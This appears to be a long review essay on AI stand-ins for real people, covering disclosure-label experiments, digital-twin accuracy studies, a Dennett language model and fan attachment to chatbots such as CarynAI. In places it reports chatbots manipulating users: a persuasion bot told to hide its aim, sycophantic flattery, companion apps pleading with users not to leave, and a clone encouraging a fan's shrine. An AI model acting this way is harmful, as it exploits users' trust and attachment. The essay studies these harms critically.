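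On a seven-point scale, people who saw the real man rated their intention to get screened at 5.80 on average, compared with 5.44 for people who saw his avatar. People also thought the avatar was less responsible than the man for the accuracy and consequences of the message, and this gap was almost three times as large for the specialist as for the blogger. Wang and colleagues call it "detachment of responsibility". Patients expect a doctor to take responsibility for bad advice, but they do not expect the same of a doctor's avatar, even when the doctor wrote the whole message.

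The avatar and the label always appeared together, so the experiment cannot show which of them lowered people's intentions to get screened. The difference was also only about a third of a point, and people who intend to get screened do not always do so.

A similar experiment found no such loss. In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori presented 338 women aged 40 to 80 with advice to have a mammogram or start psychotherapy. The advice came either from a human professional or from a realistic avatar of her, openly identified as an AI assistant. The women trusted the avatar less than the human (5.08 compared with 5.73 out of 7) but were just as willing to follow its advice (4.82 compared with 4.72). Sartore and Signori think that when a message concerns something as important as cancer, people pay attention to the message and care less about who delivers it.

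They also suggest that their result differs from Wang and colleagues' because earlier studies hid the AI or only partly disclosed it. This is unlikely, since the Chinese avatar videos carried an AI notice and the researchers excluded participants who had not realised they were watching an avatar. A better explanation may be that Sartore and Signori's avatars had their own names, Medai and Luna, so participants could see them as separate assistants rather than as doctors who had avoided responsibility for their advice. The experiments also differed in country, illness and age group, and nobody has tested which difference mattered.

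None of these participants knew the doctor, but in the pilot study *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, surgical patients used a realistic avatar of their own physician. All of them found it trustworthy, and 96.7% were satisfied with it or willing to recommend it. Most saw a strong resemblance to their doctor, although they could generally tell that it was artificial. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing a stand-in for someone the user knows and trusts. But it had no comparison group, so the patients may have trusted any clear source of information about their operation. Some may also have been reluctant to criticise a copy of the person about to operate on them.

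According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI, whether or not the disclosure is compulsory. So an MP who honestly labels a chatbot might lose some trust among constituents who still believe the chatbot's answers.

### Labels on persuasive messages

If a label makes people more careful, an argument should persuade them less when they know that an AI wrote it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

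On average, the messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, but it did not significantly change how far they shifted their views or how accurate they thought the message was. The 2024 experiment used short texts and described the AI as an expert, so a plain "AI-generated" label might have had a larger effect.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used live conversations and a plainer label. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that tried to win them over to a policy. The bot was identical for everyone, and only the notice on the screen differed:

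- One group saw no notice, and support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100.
- A second group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and support rose by 13.1 points.
- The last group saw the same label with the bot's actual instructions, which were to argue for a particular position, use facts and evidence, and conceal that it was trying to persuade. Support rose by 6.3 points.

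The label on its own had almost no effect, and the researchers could rule out one larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 98% remembered it. But 98 to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they were talking to an AI, so the label, unlike the instructions, gave almost nobody new information.

Disclosing the instructions also led people to judge the conversation more manipulative and to want stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. They did not leave early, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. But they had to chat for at least two rounds, so the experiment cannot show whether such a notice would put people off starting a conversation.

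This result matters for how stand-ins are labelled. When a singer's chatbot recommends a face cream, a notice that it is an AI may change fans' reactions little, while a notice that the operator instructed it to recommend the cream might change them much more. The experiment did not use a familiar face, so it cannot show whether affection for the singer would weaken the effect of the notice. It also used a chatbot that nearly everyone recognised as AI. A cloned voice may be harder to recognise, in which case labelling it as AI would give people new information.

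More informative warnings do not always reduce influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily. A basic AI notice had no measurable effect on how people rated the AI. Warnings about the flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far people followed the advice. People may have less reason to resist flattery than a political campaign, because flattery usually supports what they already want to do. A romantic chatbot in a celebrity's voice probably resembles the flattering AI more than a political campaign.

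Other studies find that labels do reduce influence. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced people's belief in the images' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. The labels had a weaker effect on people's willingness to share the images. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. It also describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, however, cite a 2025 study of conversations about conspiracy theories in which people were persuaded to a similar degree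 either way.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things. Yuan and colleagues found that a celebrity's likeness had more influence than an agent that was not a celebrity, while Wang and colleagues found that an avatar had less influence than the real man. Both results can be true of the same stand-in, since a labelled copy of a singer may persuade fans less than the singer would but more than a chatbot with a stranger's voice. The comparison with the stranger's voice matters more to a fan deciding how far to trust the copy, because the singer herself is rarely available.

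Labels also mean different things. The word "deepfake" suggests that somebody made the video to mislead, and Spearing and colleagues also warned viewers that its content was probably false. "AI-generated" refers only to where something came from. People have good reason to discount a fake confession, but much less reason to discount a sound argument for paying student athletes because a machine wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages, so the label's failure to make those messages less persuasive may not be a problem.

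A stand-in falls between these cases, because its label correctly identifies the voice as artificial but does not indicate whether the answers are true. Ideally, a label would make people doubt the wrong answers and keep believing the right ones. Few of these experiments measured that, because most tested only a false accusation or only sound advice.

Researchers also measure different outcomes. The women in Sartore and Signori's experiment trusted the avatar less but were equally willing to take its advice, so a survey about trust alone would have suggested that the label had made them more cautious. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants. On average, AI communicators changed attitudes and behaviour as much as human ones did, but they had less effect on what people said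 they intended to do. If this pattern holds for stand-ins, people may report more resistance to a labelled copy than their actions show.

In these experiments, only the surgical patients, and perhaps some of Pelosi's and Buma's supporters, had much of a relationship with the person copied. Liking Hugh Jackman is different from having followed a singer for ten years. A devoted fan might trust a copy more out of affection, or might notice at once that it doesn't talk like the singer.

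### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares an approved, labelled AI copy of a real person with the same chatbot without the likeness, in conversations with people who already care about that person. Such an experiment could show whether a label removes the extra trust people place in a familiar voice.

Suppose a singer lets researchers clone her voice. They build one chatbot that speaks to some listeners in her voice and to others in an unfamiliar voice of the same quality. They tell half of each group that the speaker is human and the other half that it is an AI. Every group hears the same prewritten answers, some of them wrong, such as a false tour date or a claim the singer would dispute. The researchers then count how many people accept the wrong answers.

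If the singer's voice made 20 more fans in every hundred accept a wrong answer when they thought a human was speaking, and 15 more when they knew it was an AI, knowing would have removed only a quarter of the voice's effect. Dennett's argument would then apply to labelled stand-ins too. If the effect fell from 20 to 2, supporters of disclosure would have a strong reply to him. The researchers would also have to check whether fans still accepted correct answers, because a label that made them reject those too would only have made them more doubtful in general.

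Two studies have already used parts of this design. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, a professional human coach led every session, but some clients saw the coach on a video call and others saw a lookalike avatar they believed was an AI. This made it possible to study the effect of that belief while keeping the quality of the coaching constant. For a similar reason, *Photorealistic avatars can help to improve treatment outcome expectations* used a replica of a therapist with her own appearance and voice. The replica repeated the same gestures, and its expressions did not match its words, so even a careful copy can differ from the original in ways that affect trust.

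The experiment would require temporarily deceiving half the participants into thinking that a human was speaking. The researchers would have to tell them the truth afterwards, including which answers were wrong, and the work on continued influence suggests that they should also give the right answers.

A useful version of the study would also run for several weeks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even a notice about a chatbot's purpose may become less effective as people get used to it, and a fan who talks to a stand-in every night may stop noticing the label. The researchers could add a group that sees who pays for the chatbot and what it has instructions to sell. They should also record what people do, such as whether they buy the cream or look up the tour date before booking a train.

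## Whether a stand-in says what the person would say

Extra trust in a familiar voice does less harm if the answers are ones the real person would give. Nobody could check whether AI Mark's comments on Iraq were what Mark Sewards would have said, because he had never spoken publicly about it. Survey researchers have found a way to check a stand-in's answers. They ask a person hundreds of questions, give the answers to a language model and instruct it to answer new questions as that person would. Then they ask the person the same new questions and compare the answers.

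They call these copies "digital twins", the name that Annoni and colleagues reject. A survey twin has no face or voice, and nobody chats with it. But it has the same task that AI Mark failed at, predicting what someone would say about a subject that the material leaves out.

### Two ways to score a copy

Researchers usually score twins on accuracy. They average the gap between each person's answer and their twin's, divide it by the range of the scale and subtract the result from 1. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so if a person answers 5 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

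Researchers also calculate the correlation across people, which shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. A correlation of 1 means the twins' answers rise exactly in step with the people's. A correlation of 0 means a twin's answer doesn't help predict whether its person answered higher or lower than others.

A set of twins can have high accuracy and no correlation at all. In this invented example, four people and their twins rate the statement "Hospitals need more money" from 1 to 7:

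| Person | Person's answer | Twin's answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Bola | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Carl | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Dina | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The average gap between a person's answer and their twin's is half a point, so accuracy is 1 − 0.5/6, or about 0.92. The correlation is zero because the people who answered 5 have one twin at 5 and one at 6, as do the people who answered 6. The model correctly predicts that most people agree with the statement, but not who agrees more strongly.

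Another kind of correlation compares one person's answers with their twin's across many questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports it separately from the correlation across people. It can be high even for a generic twin, because some statements get more agreement than others from nearly everyone.

### What 500 answers added

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 preregistered sub-studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The researchers measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a particular article and what they thought of hiring algorithms. Each person's digital twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with that person's earlier answers in its prompt. For comparison, the researchers also gave the model only 14 demographic facts about each person, or no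 information about them.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full set of answers did not make the twins reliably more accurate than the demographic facts did (p = 0.37, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time). It did help rank people. To show how that can happen, Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who answer 2 and 4. If their twins both answer 3, each twin is one point off. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but they put the two people in the right order. The correlation of 0.197 is still weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

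People do not match themselves perfectly either. When Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked the same panel to repeat some questions after at least two weeks, the two sets of answers matched with an accuracy of 0.817. Those were different questions from the ones in the 19 sub-studies, so 0.817 is only a rough ceiling. On that basis, the twins got about 63% of the way from random answers to a person's own consistency:

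(0.748 − 0.629) / (0.817 − 0.629) ≈ 0.63

Most of the twin's score of nearly two-thirds comes from general patterns in how people answer. A model with no personal information scored 56%, demographic facts raised that to 62%, and hundreds of personal answers added about one more point.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the answer of a model given no information about any individual (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the answer of the person it copied (0.252 away).

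Several results raise doubts about stand-ins for politicians. The correlation was lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was clearly more respectable than the others. Accuracy was higher for people with moderate views. The errors were also sometimes biased in one direction. For example, twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than their humans were, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. An MP's stand-in with the same bias would misstate the MP's position in the same way to every constituent who asked.

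Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the AI model was not the only problem. Five hundred survey answers may not reveal much about how somebody will answer an unrelated question.

### Why earlier reports looked better

Earlier reports on digital twins were much more favourable. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built copies of 1,052 American adults from two-hour interviews. The copies matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*. In Toubia and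 colleagues' own tests, the twins matched people's answers 88% as accurately as people matched their own. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives those twins' raw accuracy, without that comparison, as 71.7%, and reports that they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

Percentages like 85% and 88% are the copy's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Even random answers score far above zero on this measure. With the Columbia figures, random answers would get 0.629/0.817, or 77%, and the Columbia twins would get 92%, which is better than the 88% that sounded so promising. The Columbia result is disappointing mainly because the twins were compared with a model that had little or no information about the person, a comparison Toubia and colleagues had not made.

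Park and colleagues compared copies built from personal material with copies given only demographic facts, and the personal material helped. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites one version of their work, in which copies built from interviews matched people's answers 83% as well as people matched their own when asked again. The figure was 86% when survey answers were added to the interviews and 74% with demographic facts alone.

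The choice of questions probably explains part of the remaining difference. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which a two-hour interview about someone's life is likely to touch on. The Columbia questions ranged more widely, and many were new. Famous questions may also be easier for a model because its training text included the usual answers. Peng and colleagues tested for the default effect, people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. Their twins showed a strong effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one.

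Morris, Leff and Enns found a similar pattern in opinion polling in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their firm, Verasight, has an interest in this result because it sells surveys of real people, but the result fits the Columbia evidence.

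### Newer models and richer material

GPT-4.1 was old by late 2026, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall. GPT-4.1's best correlation was 0.232, with the randomness in its output turned down.

The strongest evidence for improvement is a 2026 revision of the interview study, in which Park and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They counted exact matches on General Social Survey questions, after removing any question that the interview had more or less asked already:

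| Source of the answers | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, given for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The personal material clearly mattered here. On a scale where 0% means always guessing the most common answer and 100% means matching people as well as they match their own earlier answers, demographic facts got the model to about 5%, and the interview and survey answers together got it to 67%. That result is stronger than the Columbia twins' 63%, which was measured from random guessing, a lower baseline. In a check on 200 participants, the richer copies also agreed more often with their own person (73%) than with a copy that had no personal information (64%), whereas the Columbia twins agreed more often with a copy that had none.

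The gains did not extend to behaviour in games with real money, where participants chose, for example, how much to share with a partner. No copy predicted their choices better than guessing the average would have, and the copies' choices were more calculating and self-interested than the participants' own. So a stand-in built from interviews may be better at reporting what someone thinks about generosity than at predicting how generous they would be.

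Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and another holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on the Columbia questions would be the best way to learn whether newer models or easier questions explain the better result.

Other work is less encouraging about predicting individuals. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built copies of members of the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, from their answers before 2023. They then tested the copies on the same people's later answers, which is close to what happens when a stand-in stays online for years. The copies helped reproduce the overall spread of opinion but were limited at predicting individuals. They did worst on subjective questions and rare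 answers.

Companies often build stand-ins from a person's writing. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their texts. Many setups had a low average error only because their predictions stayed close to the population's typical scores. GPT-4 showed the most convincing signs of detecting differences between individuals, but only for some traits.

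Most people copied by commercial stand-ins are not typical. Users go to Peter Singer's chatbot because he holds unusual views, and a copy that drifts towards common opinion would get those wrong. But Singer has published these views at length, so a model can repeat them. The survey evidence applies best to questions the person copied has never answered in public.

### Dennett's answers and the model's

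The model of Daniel Dennett was trained on his books and articles, which is far more material than any survey twin is built from. For each of ten questions, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* mixed Dennett's own answer with four from the model. The researchers did not select the model's best answers. A reader guessing at random would pick Dennett's answer 20% of the time.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out Dennett's real answer 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. Vice reports that 302 readers of a philosophy blog averaged 4.8 out of 10, and 98 ordinary online participants averaged 1.2 out of 5 on a shorter quiz. Nobody got all ten right. The experts had the most trouble with the question of whether humans could ever build a robot with beliefs and desires, although Dennett had often written about robots and consciousness.

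Dennett told Vice that most of the model's answers were "pretty good" and that he would "sign on to" a few of the best without hesitation. A few others were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong. He was informally judging 40 answers from a model built on GPT-3, but his verdict shows that a sentence can sound like Dennett and still contradict him. A current model would probably fool more readers, but it might not get his opinions right more often. Only Dennett could say which answers he agreed with, and he died in 2024.

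### What a user can and cannot check

Someone who talks to AI Mark can hear whether it sounds like Sewards, but has very little evidence of whether he holds the opinions it gives. The online participants in the Dennett quiz did barely better than chance even though the real answer was among the options. Users of a stand-in see only one answer and have nothing to compare it with.

Users also tend to ask about things they don't know. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, told Vice that if he asked GPT-3 a question he couldn't answer himself, he would have no way to assess the reply. A constituent who asks an MP's stand-in how the MP voted has the same problem, and constituents who already know have little reason to ask.

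A careful user could trust a stand-in on subjects that the person has discussed in public and doubt it on everything else, but the voice doesn't help the user tell these apart. Better voice cloning may even make this worse, because it makes the stand-in more convincing without bringing its opinions closer to the person's.

Sometimes the person has no opinion for the stand-in to match. Sewards may have a private view on Iraq, or he may never have settled on one. If he hasn't, any opinion the chatbot gives is an invention, and the faithful reply is that he has not made up his mind. Survey researchers avoid this problem by making people choose an option, so there is always an answer to score the stand-in against.

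### Errors about the world and errors about the person

When AI Mark said that Sewards had opposed the cut to Universal Credit, it made an error about the person. If it had given a constituent the wrong deadline for claiming the benefit, that would have been an error about the world. Constituents can check a deadline on a government website, and can look up a vote if they think to do so. Only Sewards can correct a false report of his opinions, and he may not know that anyone has heard one. (Whether he would be bound by such a report is a legal question.)

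Fixing a stand-in's errors about the world can make it misrepresent the person, and vice versa. On questions with a correct answer, the Columbia twins tended to show perfect knowledge where the people they modelled made mistakes. A stand-in that correctly explains a complicated tax rule the MP would have got wrong helps a constituent who needs to understand the rule, but misleads one who is judging how well the MP understands tax.

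A stand-in that copies a person faithfully also copies her mistakes. If a singer believes a false health claim, a perfect copy would repeat it in her voice to every fan who asked. The stand-in's operator therefore has to decide whether it should give her answer or the correct one, and fans could not tell which from a single advertised figure for "accuracy". Peng and colleagues suggest that twins might be more useful as well-informed advisers than as carbon copies. That would suit an anonymous assistant, but if the adviser has the singer's name and voice, fans will take the advice as hers.

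Faithful answers also go out of date. When people answer the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart, they change their answers to about a fifth of the questions. Much of that is probably uncertainty or careless clicking, since few attitudes change so fast. Over longer periods, real changes add up. Park and colleagues compared their two-week figures with an earlier study that surveyed people three times, two years apart. Answers were more consistent over the two weeks for 108 of the 131 questions they could compare. If an MP changes position, their stand-in will keep defending the old one until somebody updates its material.

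### Approved answers, citations and refusals

Limiting a stand-in to approved topics would not stop it from inventing replies. If Sewards approved "welfare", the general model would still have to make up an answer to any welfare question that his material didn't cover. When he tried a similar limit, he also found that AI Mark became hard to tell from an ordinary chatbot.

Approving whole answers would be safer. The person being copied would write or check a few hundred replies, and the model would only choose the best fit for each question. It might choose badly, but it couldn't attribute a new opinion to the person. This would take many hours of the person's time, and the conversation would feel like searching a list of frequently asked questions, so the method would suit an MP's website better than a romantic companion.

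Citations would leave more room for conversation. The stand-in would show the dated passage behind each answer, so that users could see whether the person had said it and when. The software should copy the passage directly from the stored document, because a language model can misquote from memory.

The interviews that Park and colleagues collected stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. A stand-in built from one of these interviews could therefore cite a passage for about one question in ten if it were limited to direct statements, and for perhaps half if it could also give inferences. A politician's speeches would cover more of what constituents ask, but a dating profile probably would not cover more of what its readers ask. Collecting more of the same material may not help much. When the researchers randomly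 removed 80% of each interview, exact matches fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

Some evidence suggests that showing sources need not make answers worse. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which of a person's past answers are relevant to each new question and lets a reader see which ones each prediction rests on. With OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, using this method instead of the full survey transcript raised exact matches from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of questions and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. In Jia and Sharma's tests, too, the clearest gains came from retrieving relevant passages.

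If the search finds nothing relevant, the stand-in could refuse to answer by saying, "Mark hasn't told me what he thinks about that." This is simple to build but hard to get right, because software that looks for similar text may return a speech on defence spending for a question about Iraq. Refusals also cost money. CarynAI charged fans by the minute, and they would have spent fewer minutes on it if it had often refused to give Caryn Marjorie's opinion.

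A stand-in's wording could show users when it is guessing, which its voice does not. It could say "I" only when it repeats something the person has said or approved, and otherwise say "Mark would probably say." This would work in a spoken conversation, where citations are awkward. But it would weaken the illusion of talking to the person, so companies that sell that illusion may resist it.

Before releasing a stand-in, an operator could test how much the person's own material improves its answers. The person would answer a hundred questions from real users without seeing the stand-in's replies, then answer them again a few weeks later. The operator would put the same questions to the stand-in and to the general model, which would be given only public facts, such as that Sewards is the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley. If both matched the person's answers equally well, the material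 would be adding little beyond the person's voice. The person could also mark every stand-in reply they would refuse to endorse, and the operator could publish the share of these replies for each topic.

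## Attachment to a stand-in for a particular person

Accuracy matters less to people who use a stand-in for company. A fan may know that a chatbot makes up half of what it says about a singer's childhood and still look forward to talking to it every night. Researchers call a bond with someone who doesn't know you a parasocial attachment, and they studied such bonds long before chatbots could imitate real people.

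### From radio and television to chatbots

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea of parasocial interaction in the journal *Psychiatry* in 1956. According to Hippel's *Parasoziale Interaktion* (2003), they wanted to relate television viewers' behaviour to ordinary social interaction. A host who chats to the camera behaves as if viewers could reply, and regular viewers come to feel that they know the host. One of Horton and Wohl's examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which an unnamed woman spoke to male listeners as if each were her sweetheart. She received thousands of letters proposing marriage.

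Horton and Wohl thought that such bonds were usually harmless, but could become unhealthy if they replaced a person's social life and defied reality. These two dangers can occur separately. A fan can give up his friends for a chatbot he knows is artificial, and someone who has exchanged only a few messages with a chatbot can believe that a real woman is waiting for him.

Unlike the Lonesome Gal, a chatbot can answer each person individually. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists seven features that may strengthen attachment. AI companions, which are chatbots designed for lasting relationships, have all seven at least to some degree: they appear to have an inner life, respond to the individual, seem to empathise, are always available, affirm the user's feelings, don't judge and appear to need care. Celebrities have only the first. A chatbot stand-in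 for a celebrity probably combines these features with the affection fans have built up for the person over years.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, warns that a chatbot can deepen attachment by remembering personal details or by having a stable personality with its own preferences. A copy of a well-known person has a familiar personality from the first conversation.

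### The fans who paid to talk to CarynAI

Caryn Marjorie's audience was already attached to her when she released CarynAI, a romantic chatbot, in May 2023. Lorenz (2023) reported in *An influencer's AI clone will be your girlfriend for $1 a minute* that Marjorie spent about five hours a day in a chat group that fans paid to join, and still couldn't answer everyone. She said her fans had "a really, really strong connection with me" and messaged her daily.

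The start-up Forever Voices built the chatbot by analysing 2,000 hours of Marjorie's YouTube videos and combining the result with OpenAI's GPT-4. Sternlicht (2023), in *A 23-year-old Snapchat influencer used OpenAI’s technology*, reported that the chatbot earned $71,610 in its first week from just over 1,000 users, 99% of them men. At a dollar a minute, users averaged about 70 minutes each. Some talked for hours a day, so many others must have talked much less.

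Marjorie told the Los Angeles Times that fans felt they were finally getting to know her, even though they were "fully aware that it's an AI". When Sternlicht asked the chatbot about its family and birthday, it replied that it was a "digital girlfriend" with no body or "factual biography". In the same short test, it told her that it loved her and that she would make a wonderful parent.

Some fans went to excess despite knowing this. Marjorie said she had seen fans spend thousands of dollars within days, and that one had built a shrine-like wall of photos of her with the chatbot's encouragement. Forever Voices programmed CarynAI to wind conversations down after about an hour but set no hard limit. Its founder, John Meyer, told Sternlicht that at two hours a day the company "might" start training it, "in very subtle ways", to slow down. The company charged by the minute, so shorter conversations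 would have reduced its revenue.

Marjorie presented CarynAI's cap of 500 new users a day as a response to her worries about addiction, but there may have been other reasons for it. According to *The $1-a-minute ‘virtual girlfriend’ bot has seen a surge in users* (Sternlicht, 2023), 8,000 people had paid for more than ten minutes each within 48 hours, and CarynAI briefly stopped taking new customers while it was receiving heavy attention and threats.

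Almost all of this evidence comes from Marjorie, her manager and Forever Voices, who were promoting the product. They had reason to exaggerate how much fans loved it, but less reason to invent reports of fans spending too much.

### Attached to the software, the person or both

Lopez and Taylor (2026), in *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?*, suggest that fans who use a celebrity's chatbot have two relationships at once. The software responds to them, so their exchange with it is social in some sense. But the celebrity takes no part, so their relationship with the celebrity remains parasocial, though it may feel closer.

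The photo wall fits this account, because the fan was talking to software but put up pictures of Marjorie. Within weeks of launching CarynAI, she also began selling messages she wrote herself, at a minimum of $5 each. Fans who bought them evidently did not regard the chatbot as a full substitute, though nobody has published how many fans bought both.

Some of the attachment may have little to do with any particular character. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had AI companions also talked to a plain "Study Bot" for a month. How they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot, and their responses to the two grew more alike from the third week, though the effects remained weaker with Study Bot. These chatbots were not copies of real people, but the result suggests that some fans would have become attached to almost any attentive chatbot, and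 that Marjorie's voice drew them to her chatbot in particular.

### When the service changes or closes

CarynAI stopped working on 23 October 2023, around the time of Meyer's arrest. 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI* described paying users as distraught, and Marjorie said the failure had "caused an uproar within my community". According to The Conversation, the replacement from BanterAI was meant to be more friendly than romantic. Returning fans therefore found a familiar voice with a different manner. Marjorie later closed that version too.

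Research on how people react to such changes mostly concerns invented companions. De Freitas describes an analysis of Reddit posts from before and after the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. After the change, the posts showed more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health, and the reaction was stronger than when OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. People can mispredict their grief, but the Reddit posts suggest that at least some of it is real. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), about a fifth of posts by Character.AI users showed emotional attachment, and some described grief after a chatbot disappeared.

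Fans who lost CarynAI could still watch Marjorie's videos, whereas users who lose an invented companion have no real person to follow. The videos may have comforted these fans or reminded them that Marjorie did not know them.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) points out that companies can change or close a companion without the user's consent. When a companion is a stand-in for a real person, that person may also want to end it. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm think the person copied should be free to withdraw at any time, but withdrawing may hurt users who have become attached. A month's notice would soften the loss for users, but it would also keep the person copied linked to the chatbot for another month, perhaps while it says things that horrify them.

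Companies can also make it hard for users to leave. De Freitas reports an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics made people stay longer. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one user said that her companion constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. De Freitas thinks such messages work by making people want to comfort the chatbot as well as be comforted by it. The same plea in a real singer's voice might be harder to refuse, because the fan already cares about the singer, who can be hurt.

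### Talking to the dead

People who talk to an AI copy of a dead parent know that the parent isn't there, and they were attached to the parent long before the copy existed. Meyer started Forever Voices after building a chatbot of his late father, which he called "very realistic and healing". Character.AI users have also made chatbots of dead relatives.

Attachment in these cases clearly doesn't depend on deception, but some of the marketing may still mislead. Annoni and colleagues quote the company Eternos as promising that a person's "essence lives on in perpetuity". A mourner may understand that the voice is synthetic and still hope that something of the person is in it. Meyer's experience is poor evidence about mourners in general, since he built the chatbot himself and then sold similar products.

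### Feeling close to something you know is software

The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* uses the term "dual consciousness" for feeling connected to a chatbot while knowing it cannot care about you. It quotes a Replika user who knew "in the back of my head" that the companion was an app and said it still made them happy. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found the same combination among people who turned to chatbots when lonely or sad.

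The bond can also affect what people buy. According to Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers*, participants who knew an influencer was AI-generated still judged whether they liked her and whether she understood them. Those who felt more connected to her were more willing to buy what she promoted. The study measured only immediate responses to one endorsement.

It is much less clear whether such bonds do lasting harm. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed chatbot users and found lower well-being among those who confided more in a chatbot they used for companionship, but unhappy people may simply confide more. Experiments can help show which causes which. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day. It found no overall effect on their social lives, although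 the effects depended on how humanlike users thought the chatbot was.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some were told to discuss personal matters, and about 43% of their conversations involved emotional support. By the end, this support had changed whom participants said they would choose to talk to about personal issues, even though they had not sought it out. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how these choices would have changed without one.

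None of these studies used a copy of a real person. They show that people can be attached to an AI they know is artificial, but not how much imitating a familiar person adds to that attachment.

### Comfort, practice and enjoyment

Users often describe chatbots as helpful. Lopez and Taylor analysed 813 Reddit comments by fans about Character.AI, where chatbots play celebrities as well as fictional characters. Fans wrote that they used the chatbots to extend stories they loved, to role-play, to get support without being judged, and to make up for a lack of company. Some just found them fun. Research assistants searched for comments in which fans explained why they used the site, so the sample can't show how common each motive is. It probably also misses people who tried a chatbot once and got bored, and people too unhappy to post.

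Experiments support part of what these fans describe. De Freitas and his colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief returned with each day's use but didn't build up over a week. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the paired people had met briefly beforehand.

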